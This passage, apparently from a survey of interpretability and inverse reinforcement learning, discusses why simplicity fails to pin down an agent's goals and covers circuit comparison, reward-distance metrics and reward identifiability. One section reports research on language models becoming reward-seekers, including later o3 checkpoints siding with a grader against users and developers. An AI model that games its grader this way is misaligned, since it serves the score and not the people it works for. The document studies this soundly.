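All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. Suppose that pair takes 10,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for π needs only those 10,000 bits and an instruction to run the planner. The indifferent pair adds to this program a line that returns π and another that returns 0. The greedy pair instead adds a line that returns 1 if an action matches π and 0 otherwise, and a short loop to find the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with minus signs added. If the instruction and the added code take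 at most 100 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 10,100 bits long. The same 100 bits would be enough for a person whose behaviour took a billion bits to describe.

Simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. Suppose a planner p, given a reward function R, produces the observed policy π. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function before passing it to p. Given −R, −p passes R to p, so it also produces π. If a person who wants money and plans well fits the behaviour, then so does a person who wants to lose money and plans exactly backwards, and the second description adds only two minus signs.

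The proof only works in a programming language that can express these operations briefly. One could invent a language that encodes the intended pair as a single 0 and gives every other pair an enormously long encoding. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations add at most a constant c to a pair's length, where c is small enough to seem reasonable. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

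Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair still does well because it only runs π. The greedy pair also needs to run π only once, rather than once for every available action, if its planner can read the reward function's source code and find π there. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising it only in the planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

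### Is the intended pair really longer?

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much longer. Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify exactly how irrational the person is in every situation. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for making them.

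None of this proves the conjecture. The behaviour is very complex, so the reasonable pair may also be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. If people have something like values and a separate, imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program for π might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they contain that program and a few more lines.

The reasonable pair determines both what a person does and how far each choice falls short of the best one. Unless a short program can calculate those shortfalls from the person's behaviour, the pair has to contain a lot of extra information. If such a program exists, the pair need not be much longer. Nobody has found a simple rule so far, which is some evidence that none exists, but a short rule may exist and be hard to find.

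Another reply is that the argument would also undermine physics, where few people think Occam's razor is useless. We can split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and some splits are degenerate, such as an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event. But physicists mainly use their theories to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has tried. The observer in the theorem can already predict every action and still has to decide which ones were mistakes.

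Under a prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit, a pair that is 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. An observer with such a prior might therefore reject the reversed pair because its two minus signs make it longer. But in a language with a built-in command for finding the lowest number and none for finding the highest, the reversed pair could be shorter.

NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviewers' comments on an earlier draft. One reviewer objected that the constant had no upper bound. If the constant is large, an enormous number of pairs are about as simple as the degenerate ones, so the result that the degenerate pairs are among them is not very impressive. The same reviewer thought the draft did not justify its assumption that the reasonable pair is complex even given the policy, but found the authors' later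 explanation convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't learn these from behaviour alone. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

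Knowing the algorithm behind a choice might also help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls, but she may want either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. In one version of her algorithm, she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she judges her chance from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her code seems to show what she wants, but only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

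### The smallest circuit

Researchers who study circuits often assume that a small part of the network runs a simple algorithm. As support, Méloux and colleagues cite pruning studies, in which removing many of a network's connections barely harms its performance, and the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well alone. These findings show that a small network can perform the task, but not that the large network performs it in the same way.

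One way to keep a circuit small is to check that every component in it matters. When Wang and colleagues mapped the name task in GPT-2, they tested each component by first removing a chosen set of others, then measuring how much the circuit's performance changed when they removed the component too. This change is the component's minimality score. Backups make little difference until the main heads are gone, so removing other components first can show their effect. The backups stay in the circuit for this reason, even though a smaller circuit would do the task.

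Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges removes some ambiguity. If a network has one working path and ten idle connections, the smallest of its 1,024 perfect circuits contains only the path. But if a network computes the same thing in two identical neurons, either of which would be enough, there are two smallest circuits and we can't choose between them by size. Méloux and colleagues still counted 159 mappings in their XOR network when they allowed no superfluous neurons. Sparsity also can't distinguish between two readings of one circuit, because both use the same edges.

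The smallest circuit may also be a worse account of the model than a larger one. For example, the three-edge path in GPT-2 can only blend information from the names in fixed proportions.

### Simple in which terms?

Which account is simplest depends on what counts as a single step. The made-up XOR circuit can be read as two "and not" gates feeding an OR gate, or as two neurons that copy the inputs and a third that computes XOR. If the available gates are "and not", OR and copying, with one gate per neuron, only the first reading is possible. If XOR is also available, the second reading needs only one gate besides the copying, while the first needs three.

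The choice of components has the same effect. A circuit with eight edges between three attention heads is smaller than one with six edges between five heads if we count heads, but larger if we count edges. The choice of programming language matters a little less, because the length of the shortest program differs between two languages by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. But depending on the languages, that amount can be arbitrarily large, and it can easily exceed the difference in length between two explanations of a small network.

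How simple a goal is also depends on the terms used to describe it. "Get the coin" and "go right" are both short phrases in English, but a network that receives the screen as pixels may need much more machinery to recognise a coin than to move in one direction. An observer who wants to predict what a network has learned should presumably use terms that are simple for the network, but first has to find out what those are.

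### Why simple models can predict well

Simplicity has a better record as a guide to prediction, partly because there are few simple hypotheses. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits. A program that is wrong 10% of the time has a chance of about 7 in 10 billion of getting 200 random examples right. Even if all million programs were this inaccurate, the chance that at least one would get all 200 right is less than 1 in 1,000. So if one of these programs fits all 200 examples, it will probably do well on new examples drawn in the same way.

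This argument works for any small set of hypotheses chosen in advance, simple or not. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued that it therefore fails to justify a preference for simplicity, and that algorithms favouring the most complex hypotheses could be just as efficient. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that his analysis leaves out parts of the definition that rule out such algorithms. But they, too, regard Occam algorithms as a practical basis for learning rather than a proof that simple hypotheses are true. The guarantee also covers only examples like those already seen. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" both predict the agent's behaviour well, so the guarantee can't help us choose between them.

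The Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the data about equally well, gives another practical reason to look for simple models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that accuracy then generally doesn't require complexity, although Breiman believed it usually did and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. If the good models include a complicated curve and everything sufficiently close to it, they probably also include a smoother curve with a simpler formula. Noise in the data makes this more likely because it leaves more models with about the same error. When Rudin and her colleagues predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let power engineers spot problems in the data.

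Rudin, too, finds that "simple" depends on the available models. Breiman apparently used the word for linear models and the decision trees that 1980s computers could find. A linear model of reoffending must change risk at a constant rate with age, while a slightly more flexible model can let risk fall and then level off. Rudin counts both the flexible model and a well-optimised small tree as simple.

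This is a good argument for a lender or hospital that is free to choose its model. It does not show that the simple model describes how the data arose, and Rudin recommends studying causes with methods that do not rely on a single model. It also does not show what an existing network is doing, because a large network and a one-page scorecard may have the same error rate but make decisions differently. Rudin also thinks the effect may be weaker in tasks with little noise, among which she includes computer vision and language, where very complex networks are far ahead.

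### When training favours simple solutions

Simplicity can be evidence about a trained network if training tends to produce solutions that are simple in the terms the observer uses. Suppose researchers trained 100 CoinRun agents on the original levels and 90 of them learned to go right. Before testing the next agent, they could reasonably set a prior of 9 to 1 that it would go right too, based on that count rather than on taste alone.

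Some evidence suggests that training favors simple policies. In one small grid world, policies started out simple and performed poorly, then improved in sudden jumps during training. With each jump they became more complex, by a measure based on how performance varies with small changes to the network's weights. This complexity needn't match the length of a goal written in English or a reward function written in code. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that salient features drive how agents behave in unfamiliar environments. A feature's salience to the network may be a better guide to what the network has learned than how easy the feature is to describe.

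Reinforcement learning also has selection pressures that have little to do with simplicity. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes them with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. Suppose a fraction p of a model's responses have some trait, such as a polite opening. One update makes the responses with the trait 1 + d times as likely as before, relative to the others. The fraction with the trait then rises by

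p(1 − p)d / (1 + pd)

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.2, the trait's frequency rises from 20% to about 23.1%. The trait doesn't have to cause the reward. If polite responses also happen to contain better answers, training will make politeness more common. The researchers tested this in small language models by assigning responses a trait whose correlation with their quality varied. The trait became more common when it was associated with higher reward and less common when it was associated with lower reward, and the equation closely matched the changes. A trait could not spread if no response displayed it.

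The formula also implies that, with the same small d, a trait found in half of all responses spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer". A complicated habit that a language model picked up from its earlier training may therefore beat a simple one that it rarely displays.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. The researchers verified it on several models and training set-ups. Most arguments about which traits training will spread have so far been qualitative, and these measurements give people a common way to test them.

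People have also used simplicity to infer what motivates a language model. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it is natural to suspect that a model seeks reward, because this is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning. A model that wanted something else would first have to work out that scoring well now would help it get that later. But the same considerations support other motivations that Redwood Research calls fitness-seeking, such as aiming for a high score or for whatever makes training reinforce the model's behaviour. This argument builds on an account of training in which a motivation's success depends both on how far it leads to behaviour that training reinforces and on how likely the network was to develop it in the first place, which is the only factor that simplicity affects.

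*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking with skills that are useful only in particular environments. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very unlikely, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability means the diversity must be multiplied by a roughly constant factor for it to dominate. Whether this holds in real training is still a hypothesis.

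Results so far differ between models. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with the grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. An observer can't assume that reward-seeking is the most likely motivation just because it is the simplest to state.

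Even a well-measured base rate helps us choose only between accounts that describe different networks. Training can be more likely to produce a network that goes right than one that seeks coins. But suppose "wants money and plans well" and "wants to lose money and plans backwards" are two descriptions of the same weights. Any network that fits one description also fits the other, so counting training runs can't help us choose between them.

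## Choosing what stays the same across accounts and environments

When several accounts fit the evidence equally well, an observer can report only what they all share and treat the rest as notation. For example, two reward functions that differ only by shaping rank policies in the same order. This approach is safe, but it sometimes leaves very little to report. The pairs of planners and reward functions that fit a person's behaviour have only that behaviour in common, so the observer can report what the person does but not what the person wants.

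An observer can also use invariance as a test, by checking whether an account still predicts correctly when the environment changes. The shaped rewards in the two-state example failed this test once someone swapped the buttons. Because an account can fail, passing is some evidence that it is right and not just convenient.

### Comparing reward functions without the shaping

Suppose researchers infer a reward function in a benchmark where they know the true one. Comparing the two functions' values directly would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 greatly changes the values without changing any preference. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but imply opposite preferences.

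Training an agent on the inferred reward function and watching what it does can mislead too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent does what the user wants as long as it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

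Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the functions themselves after removing any shaping. Let M(s) be the average reward for a move out of state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and let M̄ be the average of M(s) over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄

Shaping changes both the individual rewards and the averages, and these changes cancel exactly in this formula. For example, an environment might have two rooms, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every move that ends in the right-hand room. The shaped version uses a potential of 2 in that room and 0 in the other.

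| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

EPIC then removes differences of scale by calculating the correlation ρ between the two sets of corrected rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for functions that differ only by shaping and a positive multiple, and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance is a pseudometric, meaning that two functions can be at distance 0 without having the same numbers. If arriving at A, B and C is worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user but 3, 1 and 2 to the agent, and all moves count equally, the distance is 0.5. It reflects their disagreement about B and C even though both would go to A.

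Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other. This holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the comparison covers the moves that the agents would make. To achieve this, EPIC averages over moves that are impossible in the training environment, since they may be possible elsewhere. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is often inaccurate for such moves, because its training data did not include them.

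*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignore redistribution as well as shaping. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions for the jump from a ledge is above 0, although they give the jump the same average reward. A STARC distance between them is 0, because they rank all policies identically in that environment. If every jump landed on the right, the STARC distance would have to be recalculated with the new transition probabilities and would generally not be 0.

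STARC is therefore more suitable than EPIC if the environment where the agent will operate is known; otherwise, EPIC is more suitable. In a known environment, a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, whereas a large EPIC distance may not cause any loss. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot arm, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward function was about 0.9, although the real distance was 0. The method still ranked the copy as closer than any of the other functions.

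Outside benchmarks, nobody knows the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the functions that different methods infer and trusting the largest cluster of similar ones. That is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes. But if they all assume the wrong planner or discount factor, they may agree closely and all be wrong.

### When two interpretations of a network are the same

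Researchers who study circuits also need to know when two differently worded interpretations are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. An implementation is any network that the interpretation correctly describes, so equivalent interpretations must describe the same networks.

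Under this rule, two interpretations can differ even if both are true of the same network. The made-up XOR circuit fits both an "OR reading", in which two "and not" gates feed an OR gate, and an "XOR reading", in which two neurons copy the inputs and the output neuron computes XOR from them. The XOR reading also describes a second network, whose hidden neurons hold exactly a and b and whose output is 1 when they add up to 1. The OR reading doesn't describe this second network, because each hidden neuron depends on only one input and so can't act as an "and not" gate. The two readings are therefore different interpretations.

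Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity, which doesn't require knowing the interpretations. It makes variants of two models by changing components outside each model's circuit, since these changes should not affect how the model does the task. It then measures how closely a linear transformation can map one network's activations onto another's. If the two models work the same way, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants, which gives a score near 1, while the score is 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

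The researchers first tested this on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and built 100 networks from each program. Four programs sort the list and two use counting to detect duplicates. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them. Networks built from the same program had high scores. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

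On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to a version about 17 times as large. However, a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

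The answer depends on how detailed the interpretations are and how freely researchers may match their steps to parts of a network. Every network that gives the right answers implements an interpretation with a single step from input to output, so sorting and counting become equivalent. Only an exact copy of a network implements an interpretation that specifies every weight. Congruity also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and different searches give different results. Even a perfect version would only show whether two interpretations are the same. Researchers could not use it to choose between readings of the XOR circuit, because the circuit implements both.

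### Many circuits or one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether structural differences between circuits reflect different ways of doing a task. The task is to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" by copying D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed control group. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

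At first the circuits seemed specialised. In every model but the smallest, circuits for rarer words were larger. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers added the edges found in only one group to the edges shared by all five. If the extra edges for rare words did something that only rare words need, they should help much more with rare words than with others. In Pythia-1.4B, adding edges found in only one group raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on that group and 73.3 points on the other groups. Without the shared edges, accuracy was 0%. Interchange interventions also showed that the model's internal representations of rare and common words were interchangeable. The paper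 calls the misleading pattern "phantom specialization" and attributes it to small differences in the data, which determine which route ACDC keeps when several would work.

This is good evidence that Pythia copies rare and common words by the same mechanism, but weaker evidence that faithful circuits for a task always amount to one mechanism. These circuits overlapped by 37% to 79%, whereas the most different pair that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 overlapped by about 4%. The interchange interventions are stronger evidence than the accuracy scores, because the ambiguity arose from circuits that reach the same accuracy.

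The experiment also shows that keeping only what every account shares can lose most of the circuits' accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five groups recovered 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three groups recovered 99% or more in every model except the smallest.

A circuit's measured accuracy depends on which connections researchers keep when they run it. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so it can make an incomplete set of connections look complete.

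The way researchers compare circuits can also make them look more alike than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to choose the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary network with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads from each had an average overlap of 0.666, where 1 means identical sets.

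Many heads had the same score, however, and the software broke ties by their order in a list, so it tended to pick the same heads from both networks. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. The original abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, from July, had described the selected heads as stable.

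This low overlap may reflect a real difference between the two networks rather than several explanations fitting one network. But the tie-breaking problem would also affect comparisons within a single network. High overlap can mean little too when there are few groups to choose from. Repeating the search on the same sparse network gave an overlap of about 0.8 between groups of connections, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

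One result, the ranking of the networks' training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, did stay the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the search or represented the attention heads differently. Such a ranking is useful for studying how training affects circuits, but two circuits of the same size may share no components.

### Designing environments that separate reward functions

Changing the environment can eliminate some accounts, whereas comparing accounts only sorts them into groups. In Amin and Singh's approach, each experiment consists of an environment and the agent's optimal policy in it. Ng and Russell's condition gives the set of reward functions that fit that experiment. After several experiments, only the reward functions that fit all of them remain.

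An experimenter with full control over the environment needs few experiments to learn an agent's rewards. The experimenter first scales the rewards so that the agent's best state is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. To find the value of another state, x, the experimenter lets the agent choose between staying in x for good and a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability p and in the worst state otherwise. If x is worth 0.6, the agent chooses x when p is 0.5 and the gamble when p is 0.75. The value must lie between 0.5 and 0.75, so the experimenter tries 0.625 next. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices determine the value to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough in general.

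Experimenters can rarely build whatever environment they like. When they have a fixed list of possible environments, Amin and Singh recommend repeatedly choosing the one that looks most informative about the reward function. They show that this greedy strategy is within logarithmic factors of the best possible one.

The all-zero reward function fits any behaviour, so no series of experiments can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to find the right reward function only if the agent's rewards are not all the same. If an agent has a goal, the method can identify it, but the method can't show that the agent has one.

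### Recovering a reward function from two environments

An entropy-regularised agent makes mistakes, which reveal more about its reward function in each environment than the behaviour of Amin and Singh's agent, which always acts optimally. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an entropy-regularised agent in two sufficiently different environments is typically enough to recover its reward function up to a constant. Observing two such agents with the same reward function but different discount factors can also be enough, even in a single environment.

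Suppose such an agent, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, moves between two rooms and presses "right" 71% of the time in either room. It may like being in the right-hand room, or it may like pressing the button. Let c be the reward for each step in the right-hand room and b the reward for pressing "right". The log odds of pressing "right" are b + γc, because the room's reward comes one step later. The observed log odds are 0.9, so b + 0.9c = 0.9. This equation holds if the agent gets a reward of 1 for the room and none for the button, or 0.9 for the button and none for the room.

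A second agent with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 presses "right" 62% of the time. Its log odds are 0.5, so b + 0.5c = 0.5. Subtracting this from the first agent's equation gives 0.4c = 0.4, so c is 1 and b is 0. Both agents therefore get their reward from the room. If the reward had come only from the button, the second agent would also have pressed "right" 71% of the time.

In a larger environment, the observer does not know the value of any state to either agent, but has one equation for every combination of state and action. With n states and k actions, that makes nk equations in 2n unknowns. The equations determine the answer only if enough of them are independent. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

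w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The tilde marks the second agent's discount factor and transition probabilities. The condition fails if, for example, the agents' actions have no effect on what happens next. If it holds, there is at most one reward function that explains both agents, apart from an added constant.

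The equations may also be independent but too similar to be useful. In the two-room example, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 would be enough in principle, but an error of 0.01 in the difference between the log odds would change the estimate of c by 1. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change the estimate by 0.025.

Observing one agent with a deadline can sometimes replace observing two, because the agent's behaviour changes as less of the future remains. Cao and colleagues assume that the rewards stay the same over time and that the observer knows the reward for the final state. There must also be a time at which the agent could be in any state. The last requirement is a rank condition on the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. If the observer lists these times for each sequence of actions, the number of linearly independent lists must equal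 the number of states.

With two time steps and a start in the left room, staying put gives 1.9 for the left and 0 for the right, while moving gives 1 and 0.9. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the condition holds. If both buttons led to the right room, only the second list would be possible, so the rank would be 1 and the observer could not recover the rewards.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is easier to check and extends it to more than two agents. It also proves that the reward function is not identifiable when the environment includes variables that the agents cannot influence. For example, if an agent cannot influence the weather, its liking for sunshine doesn't affect its choices, but it would matter if the agent could later move somewhere sunnier.

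### Rewards that depend only on the state

Observers often have just one environment but want a reward function that will work in others. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state. In their method, a network called the discriminator learns to tell a demonstrator's moves from a learner's, while the learner practises fooling it. The discriminator bases its judgement on a score for each move:

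f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the inferred reward, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping. If the score were a single unrestricted function of states and actions, it would measure how good each action is in the training environment. An agent trained on that score in another environment might imitate the demonstrator's moves even where they no longer made sense. Splitting the score lets h account for the shaping, so that g can represent the reward alone.

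Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward function up to a constant if each action has only one possible result, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is *decomposable*. In a decomposable environment, if we know the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state for every possible move, we can work out each function up to a constant.

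A game that alternates strictly between day states and night states is not decomposable. Adding 1 to the reward in every day state and subtracting 1/γ in every night state would not affect the agent's choices, because the changes cancel over each day and night. If a new game let the agent make the day last longer, the changes would no longer cancel.

The researchers used small, randomly generated environments where the true reward depended only on the state. They recovered this reward, up to a constant, by allowing only rewards that depend on the state. They then changed how the environment worked and trained new agents on the inferred rewards. These agents behaved optimally or nearly so, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

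In the two-room example, assuming that the reward depends only on the state sets b to 0, so the observer can conclude from the first agent alone that the room is worth 1. This is correct if the agent likes the room. If the agent likes the button, the observer reaches the same conclusion and wrongly predicts that a less patient agent would press "right" 62% of the time, when the true figure is 71%. The assumption is therefore a guess about what will stay the same, and the observer needs another environment to test it.

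### When the goal changes with the environment

These methods also assume that the agent has the same reward function everywhere, and the usual interpretation of the moved coin in CoinRun makes the same assumption. An agent that wanted coins only when they were at the end of a level would also have run past the moved coin.

Sometimes the data contradict the assumption. In the two-room example, if both agents have the same reward function, the difference between their log odds must be the same in each room. If the difference were 0.4 in one room and 0.1 in the other, no single reward function would fit. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, the common reward function either is unique up to a constant or does not exist. If it does not exist, the observer cannot tell whether the goal changed or the assumed planner was incorrect.

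A change of goal can also go unnoticed. Suppose the patient agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the room and nothing for the button, while the impatient one gets 0.5 for the button and nothing for the room. Their log odds are again 0.9 and 0.5, so the observer would conclude that both like the room. A third agent with γ = 0.2 might reveal the mistake. Its log odds would be 0.2 if it liked the room, but 0.5 if it liked the button as much as the impatient agent does.

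An observer can always restore a single reward function by including the environment in the state. For example, "get coins in green levels and go right in blue ones" counts as one unchanging goal. But an observer who adds such clauses freely can fit any behaviour and has no basis for predicting what happens in a red level. Sometimes a more general goal explains the differences better. Someone who carries an umbrella only when it rains, for instance, may want to stay dry in all weather. The evidence for a stable goal is stronger if the goal correctly predicts behaviour in environments the observer didn't use to choose it.

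### When a stable goal is not enough

Knowing an agent's goal, even one that never changes, may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on what it believes its actions will cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict if they know the agent's goal but not its *world model*, the set of cause-and-effect relations that guide its choices. They assume that the agent picks whatever is best according to this model, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model is right about the effects of every available action in the original environment.

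In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to get a good outcome for as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only a patient's blood pressure, treatment and result, not their type. The AI will then treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the good level.

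The table shows two world models that the AI might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Outcomes without it, in both models | Outcomes with it, in model A | Outcomes with it, in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
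| 2 | Poor | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | Poor | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Good | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Poor | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without the second drug, the models make the same predictions for every patient. Treatment 1 works for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI with either model prefers treatment 1. With the second drug, model A implies that treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Model B implies that treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An AI with model A would therefore keep prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0. An observer who saw the AI only in the original environment could never determine which model it had.

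The second drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, the 40% of patients who already have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. We don't know how well either treatment would work for the other 60% once their blood pressure is fixed. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 works for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

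In the worst case for treatment 1, its success rate is 0.4 and treatment 0's is 0.8, a difference of −0.4, as model B implies. In the worst case for treatment 0, its success rate is 0.2 and treatment 1's is 1, a difference of −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's worst-case difference were above zero.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, because every world model that fits the data makes that action worse than some alternative. An agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every action but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent, and the medical AI meets neither. With three, the AI would be weakly predictable if the observer could rule out a dangerous treatment, and that might be enough for safety.

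Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. With the second drug, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so every grounded AI with this goal would choose treatment 1.

These bounds allow for every world model that fits the observed behaviour, however strange. An observer who knew that the AI had learned physiology from medical textbooks might reasonably consider some of these models much more likely than others, but that judgement would rest on evidence about the AI's training. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their condition for ruling out an action fails, the observed behaviour fits two world models that disagree about whether the action is best, so a better analysis of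 the same data would not help. Watching the AI treat simulated patients who take the second drug could settle this case, if the AI treats them as it would treat real ones.

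## Choosing by intervening on the network's internals

Changing a network's activations can distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every input but give different causes for it. Such an experiment can show three things about a group of neurons. The group is *necessary* for an answer if the network no longer gives the answer without it. It is *sufficient* if copying its activations into a run on a different input produces the answer. It *carries content* if its activations vary with what the answer depends on, such as the country a question asks about, and the answer changes with them. If either of two neurons can produce an answer alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A neuron with the same activation on every input can be necessary without carrying any content, just as a television needs a power cable that doesn't affect which programme it shows.

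If the CoinRun agent stops going right when certain neurons are removed, those neurons don't necessarily represent a destination, because the agent may need them to move in any direction.

### What to put in a neuron's place

The result of removing a neuron depends on what replaces its activation. Replacing it with zero removes everything the neuron contributes, including any part that is the same for every input. Replacing it with the neuron's average over other inputs keeps that constant part and removes only what is specific to this input. Using the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen input swaps one input's information for another's. In activation patching, the researcher picks the other input deliberately, to see whether the output moves in a predicted direction.

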